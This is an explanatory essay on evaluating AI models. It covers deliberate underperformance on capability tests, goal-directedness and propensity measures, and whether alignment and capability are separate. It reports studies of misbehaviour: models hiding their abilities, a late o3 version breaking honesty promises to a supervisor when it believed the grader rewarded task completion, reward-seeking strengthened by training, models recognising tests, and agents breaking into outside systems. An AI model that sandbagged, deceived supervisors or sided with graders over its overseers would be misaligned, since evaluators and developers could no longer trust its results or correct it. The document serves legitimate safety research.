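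The lack of reports of success is useful evidence that the model can't do the task, because many users wanted it to succeed and had an incentive to find prompts that worked. It would be surprising if poor prompts or occasional refusals explained why all of them failed. A model that consistently held back for everyone could also explain the lack of reports, but it would have had to hold back across a huge variety of situations, many of which didn't look like tests.

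Claims that a model can't do something can also go out of date quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models that existed in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

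### Whether the worry is overstated

Even so, deliberate underperformance may be a minor problem for current models. The small models in Cacioli's experiments either ignored an explicit instruction to do badly or followed it clumsily. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss the AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026. They observe that people noticed this behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". If models are bad at concealment in general, they are probably bad at concealing their abilities too.

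The results are also reassuring if models rarely hold back. In the first example, if there is a 1 per cent chance that a capable model doesn't try, the probability that the model is capable after one failure is 1.5 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent if a capable model is sure to try. Ordinary mistakes by capable models contribute more to that probability than unwillingness does. Even if an unwilling model never tries on any attempt, enough failures will bring the probability that the model is capable down to about 0.25 per cent.

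However, the known incidents are only those somebody noticed, so they can't show that no model hides its traces well. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Cacioli's models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and he warns that more capable models may underperform by choosing wrong answers based on their content. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and call for urgent investment in methods of controlling AI agents.

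For most failures on most tests, a missing skill or a poor prompt is still a much more likely explanation than a hidden aim. An evaluator comparing two models' chemistry scores can reasonably ignore a 0.25 per cent chance that one of them is concealing its ability. A developer whose safety case depends on a model being unable to cause a catastrophe may not be able to ignore that chance. The developer would also need a good reason to believe that the chance of holding back is as low as 1 per cent.

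## Measuring a model's motivation with its capability held fixed

An evaluator could check whether a model holds back by testing it on each part of a job separately, then giving it the whole job and seeing whether it does the parts as well as before. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tried this with simulated toy blocks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that does its best can therefore be fully goal-directed, even if a stronger model that holds back outperforms it.

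Their measure compares three returns, a return being the total reward for a task:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

The random return is what a model would get by choosing its actions at random, and the full-use return is what it would get by making full use of its relevant capabilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower and the return is the tower's height in centimetres. If the random return averages 14, the full-use return is 17 and the model's towers average 16, its goal-directedness is (16 − 14) / (17 − 14), or 2/3. A model that does only as well as chance scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. A score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated what the model can do.

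### Building towers

In the information-gathering task, the model had three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. A model comparing a 9-centimetre block with an 8-centimetre one would pick the wrong block about one time in five if it took one reading of each, and less than one time in 200 if it took ten.

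In the cognitive-effort task, the model was given the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks between two towers so that the shorter tower was as tall as possible. There are 15 ways to divide five blocks, so the model had to list and compare them. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers, while the software replaced about one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted a Wikipedia excerpt as a distraction. A fourth task combined all of this and also required the model to measure the blocks first.

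Nobody can observe the full-use return, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it from tests of separate skills. They tested how well the model could estimate one block's height, list the possible arrangements, work out how tall the towers in an arrangement would be, pick the best arrangement and build a given one. They then simulated a model that made the same mistakes in the full task as in these tests. For the two-block tower, the simulation added an error from the model's height estimates to each block's true height, then chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If the true heights are 9, 8 and 7.5 and the errors are −0.2, −0.4 and +0.3, the estimates are 8.8, 7.6 and 7.8, so the simulated model chooses the first and third blocks and gets 16.5 instead of 17. They averaged 10,000 such simulations to estimate the full-use return.

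Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on the information-gathering or combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when it had a tower to build than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of the readings were above 10 centimetres, the maximum height of a block. The model wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but it built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

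A model can take fewer measurements without slacking. In another run, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two once each, and built the tallest possible tower. The goal-directedness score therefore depends on the towers the model builds, not on how many measurements it takes.

The goal-directedness scores also differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, at least for stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for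 them, so the results may not apply to the models people use now.

In a further experiment, the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers in the information-gathering task and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. The weights were the same throughout, so this is some evidence that a model's effort can vary while its ability stays fixed. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of the return estimated for full use of its abilities.

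Something other than motivation may explain part of that shortfall. Models often do worse in long conversations, so Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the same steps in a single conversation, asking for one step at a time. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length wasn't the whole explanation. But they may have lacked the ability to combine the steps, as Qu's small models did, and we wouldn't call that a lack of motivation. According to the logs of the block tasks, the models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring before stacking, but in the three tasks with two towers, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

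### Whether models try on the small tasks

The method assumes that a model uses its full ability when given a single small task. Suppose a model could build towers averaging 18 centimetres, but takes so few readings in the height test that the simulation predicts 17. If its towers actually average 16, its true goal-directedness is (16 − 14) / (18 − 14), or 1/2, but the evaluator will report (16 − 14) / (17 − 14), or 2/3. A model that put equally little effort into the height test and the tower task would get a perfect score of 1.

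Everitt and colleagues consider it plausible that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. They add that if small tasks needed just as much, the models would have scored 1, or the length of the conversation would have explained why they didn't. This is good evidence that the models tried less hard in the larger tasks, but not that they did all they could in the smaller ones. In one height test, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings, averaged them and stopped, although there was no limit on the number of readings. The standard error of that average is about half a centimetre, and 97 more readings would have reduced it to less than a tenth of a centimetre. The researchers also use the number of readings in this test as another measure of goal-directedness, modelled on tests of how long people persist when each further effort gains them less. That measure makes sense only if some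 models try harder than others on the height test.

A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Holding back on the small tasks can only raise the score, so a model that scores 2/3 is probably no more goal-directed than its score suggests, unless it has trouble combining the steps. But a model that scores 1 may be holding back on every task.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* grants that adjusting for capability could in theory deal with the stone that craves cheese. The stone's full-use return equals its random return, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. The paper's question about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer, such as whether a tennis player wants to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. The prompt for the cognitive-effort task asks for towers "of roughly equal height" and also for the lower one to be as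 tall as possible. A model that took rough equality as its goal could achieve it, stop early and get a lower score.

The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its output short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring five blocks 20 times each. Such a model could balance tall towers against short answers perfectly and still score 2/3. The score would correctly measure how fully the model pursued tall towers, but it would be a mistake to call the model unmotivated.

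One can also hold capability fixed by giving the same agent two closely matched tasks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an agent based on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B moved around a grid towards a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. It had already managed the harder version, so it was able to go straight to the goal. It may have been attracted to keys, or wrongly concluded that a key must be there for a reason.

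### Questions that need little ability

An evaluator can ask questions so easy that capability should hardly matter, instead of estimating a model's capability and adjusting for it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues produced about 350 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). In one question, a researcher can choose a certain grant of $500, a certain grant of $400, or a 75.2 per cent chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so the $500 grant is the best choice.

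They had GPT-4.1 give each question a band, the range of propensity levels at which a model would probably answer correctly. In full, their formula multiplying a rising curve by a falling one is:

P(success) = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−a′(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a′(u − θ)))

Here θ is the model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The quantities A and a′ correct a problem with narrow bands. If we simply multiplied two ability curves with a slope of 1, a model in the exact middle of a band from 0 to 1 would succeed only 39 per cent of the time. But an unbiased model should have no trouble choosing a blue pot with $101 in it over a red pot with $100, even though a slight fondness for red would lead to the wrong choice. If a is the original slope and r is half the width of the band, the corrections are:

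a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = (1 + e^(−a′r))²

For a band from −2 to 4 and a slope of 1, r is 3, a′ is about 1.40 and A is about 1.03. The table compares the resulting chances of success with those from the standard ability formula, for a question of difficulty −2 and the same slope:

| Level (θ) | Propensity with a band from −2 to 4 | Ability with difficulty −2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
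| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The two columns are similar up to the middle of the band and diverge beyond it.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured a model's propensity by finding the value of θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. They did this for 12 models, with prompts that told each model to show a propensity at one of seven levels from −3 to 3. In most cases, the estimates correlated with the instructed levels at 0.9 or more. But the estimate for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 stayed on the prudent side of zero even when the model was told to make claims about things it didn't know. The researchers couldn't tell whether it was resisting the instruction or unable to follow it.

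With no instructions about risk, the same model scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which would make it extremely risk-seeking. It may prefer risk, but a model that couldn't do the arithmetic and picked the largest sum on offer would also look risk-seeking. So even easy questions may not remove the influence of capability.

The researchers also tested whether propensities help to predict success. They used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model that always answered would often be wrong. For each language model, they trained one statistical predictor on 18 ability demands of each question, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of science, and another on those demands plus the propensity bands. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.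 Adding the band for ultracrepidarianism raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69.

On six existing tests, including two American admissions exams, adding propensities to capabilities raised the predictor's score by 0.019 when it had seen no questions from the test. When it had seen some, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from zero. Propensities may therefore be most useful for predicting how a model will do on an unfamiliar kind of test, though the gain is small even there. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also state that the combination predicts better than propensities alone, but they report only a comparison with capabilities alone.

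### Whether more is always better

If more of a capability never hurts performance but more of a propensity eventually does, we could tell them apart by how performance changes as each increases, without mentioning anyone's aims. Persistence and caution are useful test cases because the effect of increasing them seems to depend on the task.

Measurements are free in the block tasks, so persistence can only help, and by this criterion it would be a capability. If each measurement cost money, it would be better to stop at some point, and persistence would be a propensity with a band. Persistence can be harmful even when it costs nothing. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) cites several studies in which models performed worse after longer reasoning. In the height test, some of the weaker models also got stuck repeating the same measurement, which anyone who only counted measurements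 would mistake for great persistence.

In the choice between 10 dollars for certain and two gambles, too much or too little caution leads to the wrong option, so the right level lies in a band. For the question about research grants, GPT-4.1 set the band from −1 to 3, where 3 is the top of the scale. Even the most cautious model should answer that question correctly, so caution looks like a capability there.

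The battery of 28 propensities that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 consists entirely of one-sided questions, 8,376 of them, which a model can get wrong by having too little of a propensity or too much, but not both. In an example from their guidelines, a system that runs a local power grid can pool its capacity with a neighbour's during a surge, or refuse and lose its whole sector. Only an extremely uncooperative system would refuse, and no system would get the question wrong by being too cooperative. A system can get other questions wrong by being too cooperative. If models above −2 on the scale are likely to get one question right, and models below 1 are likely to get another right, only models between −2 and 1 are likely to get both right. The peak in the middle therefore comes from including both kinds of question in one test.

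Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system's propensities. They had GPT-4o write each question with an intended band, then had GPT-5.1 assign a band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions, and their lower and upper ends each differed by at most one level for 83.2 per cent. This is evidence that the two models interpret the questions similarly, but not that the questions measure what they should. Romero and colleagues invite others to propose further propensities and warn that some "may end up being a capability instead".

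The claim that more capability never hurts is true of a model's best possible score, but not of its actual score. A model that gains a skill without losing any can still do everything it could do before, so the best score it could get can't fall. But if agent C, which tries to earn as little reward as possible, becomes more skilled, it will earn even less. A model that gets better at recognising dangerous chemistry may refuse more questions and lose marks for it. The curve for ability rises only if the test-taker uses whatever ability it has to find and give the right answer, so we can't use the curve's shape to define capability without mentioning aims.

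### Systematic and random errors

Hägele and colleagues tried to learn about models' goals from whether their mistakes are consistent. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

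The researchers associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance with behaviour that doesn't consistently serve any goal. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. On easy general-knowledge questions, this share was lower for larger Qwen3 models than for smaller ones. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that future AI failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a misaligned goal.

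Models also reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. Partly because of confounds like this, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is true. The best reply is a comparison of different attempts at the same question. On science questions, a model's longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence than its shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

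Treating bias as a sign of a wrong goal is harder to justify. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that bias can come from a lack of ability. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The smallest networks were consistently off target, presumably because they couldn't follow the right path rather than because they were heading somewhere else. The researchers' measure would also count a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything as perfectly coherent. A reply on behalf of the “Hot Mess” paper accepted some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what was measured.

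Variance is some evidence about a model's capability. If a model's errors are mostly random, another attempt will often correct them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. But *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that variance combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies.

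Deliberate failure can also produce variance. Suppose three models each answer the same ten-option question many times. We record each answer as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Its error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer's values, which is 2 for every wrong answer. The first model has a false belief and always picks the same wrong option, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second knows nothing and guesses at random. Its average error is 1.8, of which 0.9 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. The third knows the right answer and deliberately picks at random from the other nine options. Its error is 2, of which about 0.89 is variance, so its error-incoherence is about 0.44.

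The model with the hidden aim therefore looks much more like the guessing model than like the one with a consistent mistake. Its below-chance score distinguishes it from the guessing model, but if it deliberately chose the right option in a tenth of its attempts, its answers would have the same distribution as random guesses.

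## Whether alignment and capability are separate axes

Everitt and colleagues tried to score how fully a model pursues a goal, independently of its abilities. People who discuss AI safety often picture a similar division as a graph, with capability on the horizontal axis, alignment on the vertical axis and each model as a point. A model at the bottom right is very capable but pursues something its developers and users don't want, while one at the top left tries to help but gets a lot wrong. If this picture is right, making a model more capable does not also make it more aligned, so developers have to work on alignment separately.

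The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom illustrated with a similar graph, concerns agents that could exist. The two-axis picture is about models that developers have trained, and it assumes that we can rank those models by how aligned they are.

It isn't obvious that we can treat alignment and capability as separate axes. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of tests for traits such as scheming, flattery and factual accuracy. If one underlying quantity determined the scores, the models would rank in much the same order on every test. Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated, averaged only 0.107 over all pairs of tests. This is still more than chance would produce, since shuffled scores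 gave averages between about −0.02 and 0.03.

Jagadeesh and colleagues take the result as a sign that the tests partly reflect shared tendencies. But the result also means one model can easily rank above another on honesty and below it on scheming. Which of the two is more aligned then depends on how much weight we give each test, just as a goal-averaged measure of intelligence depends on the weights of the goals.

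### One body of knowledge, opposite uses

A chemist who knows how a nerve agent works can use that knowledge to treat victims or to poison people. The case for treating alignment and capability as separate axes depends on whether training can likewise change how a model uses its knowledge without removing that knowledge. Harding and Sharadin thought that training on human ratings mostly does this, by changing how often a model tries to do something.

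More recently, Jagadeesh and colleagues generated realistic conversations in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, each designed to call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction. They then compared two models given equal amounts of reinforcement learning, one on the usual training data and the other with 5 per cent of that data replaced by the new conversations. On 53 independently designed tests of alignment and benefit to users, the second model did better on 44, and the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three.

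Both models used the same amount of computing power, so that doesn't explain the improvement. But their capabilities may still have differed, because the new conversations may also have taught skills, such as judging which medical claims one can defend. Two further versions of the experiment make it less likely that new skills explain the whole improvement. When the new conversations were all about health, the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. When the new conversations left out health and science, the model still did better on nine of ten health tests. It is unlikely to have learned medicine from conversations about subjects such as law, so it was probably making better use of the medicine it already knew.

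A hospital choosing between the two models would see only that one gave better medical answers, and might reasonably call it more capable, even though the change looks like a move straight up the graph.

The result may also depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

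### When users want good work

Under one common definition, an AI is aligned if it does what its user intends. People who use a chess program intend it to win, so a program that wins more often is both more aligned and more capable. Faster computer chips can also make a model more aligned, because they let developers train models whose answers are closer to what users wanted, though people don't usually think of chip design as alignment research. Alignment and capability are therefore not independent under this definition, since many gains in capability are automatically gains in alignment.

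Christiano avoids this consequence by defining alignment in terms of what the AI is trying to do. Under his definition, a chess program that tries to win but loses every game can be as aligned as a champion program.

To be competent at most jobs, a model has to know what its users intend, but it can know this without trying to bring it about. One can still argue that alignment is part of capability, because most requests leave a lot unsaid. A manager who asks for a report half as long doesn't want every second word removed, and a model that can't work this out is bad at its job. It seems right that a highly capable model has to understand what people want. But a con artist also has to understand this, and someone with no compassion can run a company well.

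When training on human ratings improves a model, it can be hard to say whether its alignment or its capability has improved. In an early success of this method in 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings to produce InstructGPT. Human judges preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, the judges preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. OpenAI described the improvement as better alignment, but users could equally have called InstructGPT a more capable product.

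The training also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI largely reversed these losses by mixing some pretraining back in. These results would be hard to explain if alignment and capability were a single property, because the same training improved the ratings and lowered the test scores.

### Following an instruction reliably

If a model can design a chemical weapon in at least half of its attempts, that is clearly a capability. Obeying an instruction never to design one at least 99.999 per cent of the time, or with at most ten failures in a million requests, is arguably a capability too. It is difficult because the model has to recognise requests that someone has disguised as homework or split between several conversations.

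The obvious objection is that such obedience also requires a propensity. Almost any adult can go through life without robbing a bank. When someone does rob one, we don't usually conclude that he was unable to refrain.

A reliability score combines alignment and capability. Suppose one model refuses every weapons request it recognises but recognises only 99 per cent of them, and another recognises them all but chooses to help with 1 per cent. Both fail on 1 per cent of requests. If each prompt openly stated what the request was for, only the first model should stop failing. Getting better at recognising disguised requests would also help only the first model.

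*Alignment will happen by default* argues that some apparent misalignment is ignorance. It cites an experiment in which a model sometimes carried out insider trades. Prompts that strongly discouraged misbehaviour reduced the rate to nearly zero, and prompts that strongly encouraged it raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. The essay concludes that the model had been unsure how to balance helpfulness against harm, and that more capable models should make fewer such mistakes. This argument is plausible where a clear instruction removes the problem, but it gives no reason to expect that greater capability will help with a model that knows what its developers want and does something else.

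### Scores that rise together

*Safetywashing* (2024) found across dozens of models that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used in training. If alignment required no skill, safety scores might have had little to do with general ability. The correlation also means that a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

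The paper proposes to define AI safety, for research purposes, as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general gains in capability. This is a sensible rule for deciding which research to fund, because developers will improve general capability anyway. But the two axes then look independent partly because the definition excludes safety improvements that come from general capability. If a model becomes less likely to recommend a fatal combination of drugs because it has learned more pharmacology, its users are safer, but the improvement would not count as progress in safety.

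*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* lists techniques that people often describe as safety measures but that can also improve a model's general performance.

More recently, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that total scores on seven of their traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, as OpenAI's models also became more capable. Among the alignment tests, the total correlated most strongly with a test of factual accuracy, at 0.85. Knowing more facts helps a model on such a test, so knowledge may account for part of the rise, though greater honesty about what it doesn't know would also help.

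A correlation across models from different years is especially hard to interpret. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Year | Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A | 40 | 50 |
| 2024 | B | 50 | 40 |
| 2026 | C | 80 | 90 |
| 2026 | D | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the correlation between capability and safety is 0.88, but in each year the more capable model was less safe. Developers may have improved both properties by separate means between 2024 and 2026, in which case making model C more capable would not by itself make it safer.

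Even a very high correlation between alignment and capability would not make them the same property. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but an adult can gain weight without growing taller. Experiments that change one property and check whether the other changes are better evidence than correlations, and Jagadeesh and colleagues' comparison comes closer to such an experiment than any survey of existing models does.

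### Training for success and changing the aim

Reinforcement learning can also connect alignment and capability by changing both at once. According to *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), the model becomes more skilled at a behaviour that earns high reward, and the motivation behind that behaviour grows stronger at the expense of others the model might have acted on.

Suppose that in 20 per cent of its attempts at a task, a model thinks about what its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, will reward. These attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, so the model's overall success rate is 44 per cent. If a round of training makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its success, the new share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader is:

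(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27

After ten such rounds the share is about 94 per cent, and the overall success rate is about 59 per cent, up 15 percentage points. Neither kind of attempt succeeds more often than before, so the whole gain comes from a change in what the model thinks about. An evaluator would nonetheless report it as a rise in capability. The change may also affect the model's behaviour in situations where nobody wants it to please a grader.

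Biologists describe the same process with the Price equation. In its simplest form, which covers selection alone, it is:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness / average fitness

With reward as fitness, the covariance in the example is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.032. Dividing by the mean reward, 0.44, gives a change of about 0.07, from 0.20 to 0.27, as before. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a small simulation where reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that earned no reward became more common when it tended to occur in better actions, and less common when it tended to occur in worse ones. If none of the available actions showed the trait, training couldn't change how common it was.

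### Models that side with their grader

A model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what the models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one behaviour and the developer's leadership preferred the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. In both cases, a model that follows its developers should do what the leadership prefers, and a reward-seeking model should do what the grader prefers.

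The documents have to cover both parties, because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about an invented European law on programming style and inferred that the leadership supported it. When the documents covered two opposed parties, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

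Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor to be honest and breaking it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
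|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early version's odds of breaking a promise were about twice as high when it believed that the grader rewarded completing the task, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. The late version often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing between the two, so misunderstanding what its developers wanted doesn't explain why it broke the promise.

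The late version may have been somewhat better at applying what it had read, but that alone doesn't fit the rest of the results well. Across 14 other coding tests of style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training. The models' choices between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. If training had mainly improved the models' use of the documents, any preference between those parties should have become more visible too.

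Capability training doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, and nobody has yet established which difference explains the contrasting results.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. But cheating and reward-seeking are different, as Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A system can exploit a flaw in its reward without knowing what a grader is, and a model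 that wants a high score may solve a programming problem honestly because it expects the grader to catch a faked solution. The honest solver behaves exactly as its developers intended, so it would get full marks on an ordinary alignment test.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers train models on many kinds of task to make them generally capable. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that this variety may encourage reward-seeking. If 10,000 training attempts all involve one task, a habit that works only on that task can be practiced in all of them. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, such a habit can be practiced in only ten, while working out what the grader rewards can still be practiced in all 10,000.

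In this mathematical model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided there are enough different tasks. The rarer it starts out, the more tasks are needed, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training, so that researchers can compare and test such arguments quantitatively.

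The prediction in *Physics of RL* depends on strong assumptions. Thinking about the grader must give an advantage on average, and skill at it must carry over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. Skills learned without thinking about the grader must also not help a model that does think about it. The essay calls this last assumption unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic is also useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

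Like reward-seeking, trying to do what the user wants is a strategy that works on almost all tasks. If graders always rewarded what users wanted, training on varied tasks would give reward-seeking no obvious advantage. But if a grader rewards something else on 2 per cent of tasks, a model that does what the user wants loses reward on those tasks, and training pushes it towards doing what the grader rewards. The argument is therefore most worrying when training is varied and its graders are flawed.

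Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about widely applicable patterns of thought. It adds that a model with a hidden long-term goal needs an extra step of reasoning, which is that it should seek reward only while doing so serves the goal. The model might never use that step during training, so the step could fade and leave a model that simply seeks reward.

Developers may still be able to influence the two separately. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* observes that training constrains a model's motivations less tightly than its actions, because different motives can lead to the same rewarded action. It suggests that developers could use this freedom to keep a model's values good even in training that rewards greedy or harmful behaviour. If this worked reliably, such training could make a model more skilled without changing its aims.

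### Judging a more capable model

Suppose a developer releases a model that is much more capable than the last one. If alignment and capability were the same property, the new model would also be better aligned, and separate safety tests would be unnecessary. If they are two properties that have usually risen together, the new model is probably better aligned too, but only if the cause of that correlation is still present. For example, earlier models may have improved on both because their developers added more alignment data each time. A new model with ten times the capability training and no more alignment data could be more capable without being better aligned. The o3 results suggest that capability training can even make a model's aims worse.

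A more capable model can score higher on alignment tests without having different motivations, so high scores would not settle the question. A reward-seeking model might correctly guess what a test's designers want on 70 per cent of questions, and a more capable successor might do so on 95 per cent. The alignment score would rise from 70 to 95 per cent, although both models were still seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred, so they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

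A developer who can't be sure of a model's aims may try to limit what it can do. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper that this should be a separate goal from alignment. In their view, alignment often depends on context and people's preferences, whereas capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to bypass them. Developers could choose what goes into the training data, alter the model's weights or internal activity, and add filters around the finished system. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining these methods because each fails in its own way.

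These limits are called capability control but defined as restrictions on a model's behaviour. The difference between limiting capability and restricting behaviour disappears if a limit holds against every prompt and every kind of further training within some budget, because the model is then unable, by the elicitation-relative definition, to do what the limit forbids. The developer wouldn't need to know whether the model is motivated to do it. A limit that holds only against the methods someone has tried gives much less assurance because, as with a failed capability test, an untried method might succeed.

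Hard limits also affect useful work, since removing what a model knows about nerve agents would make it less useful to a doctor treating victims. Siddiqui and colleagues list such dual-use knowledge among the unsolved problems. Another unsolved problem is that a model may combine permitted skills into a forbidden one, so a developer who has removed every example of a dangerous procedure still has to check whether the model can work it out from the skills it has left.
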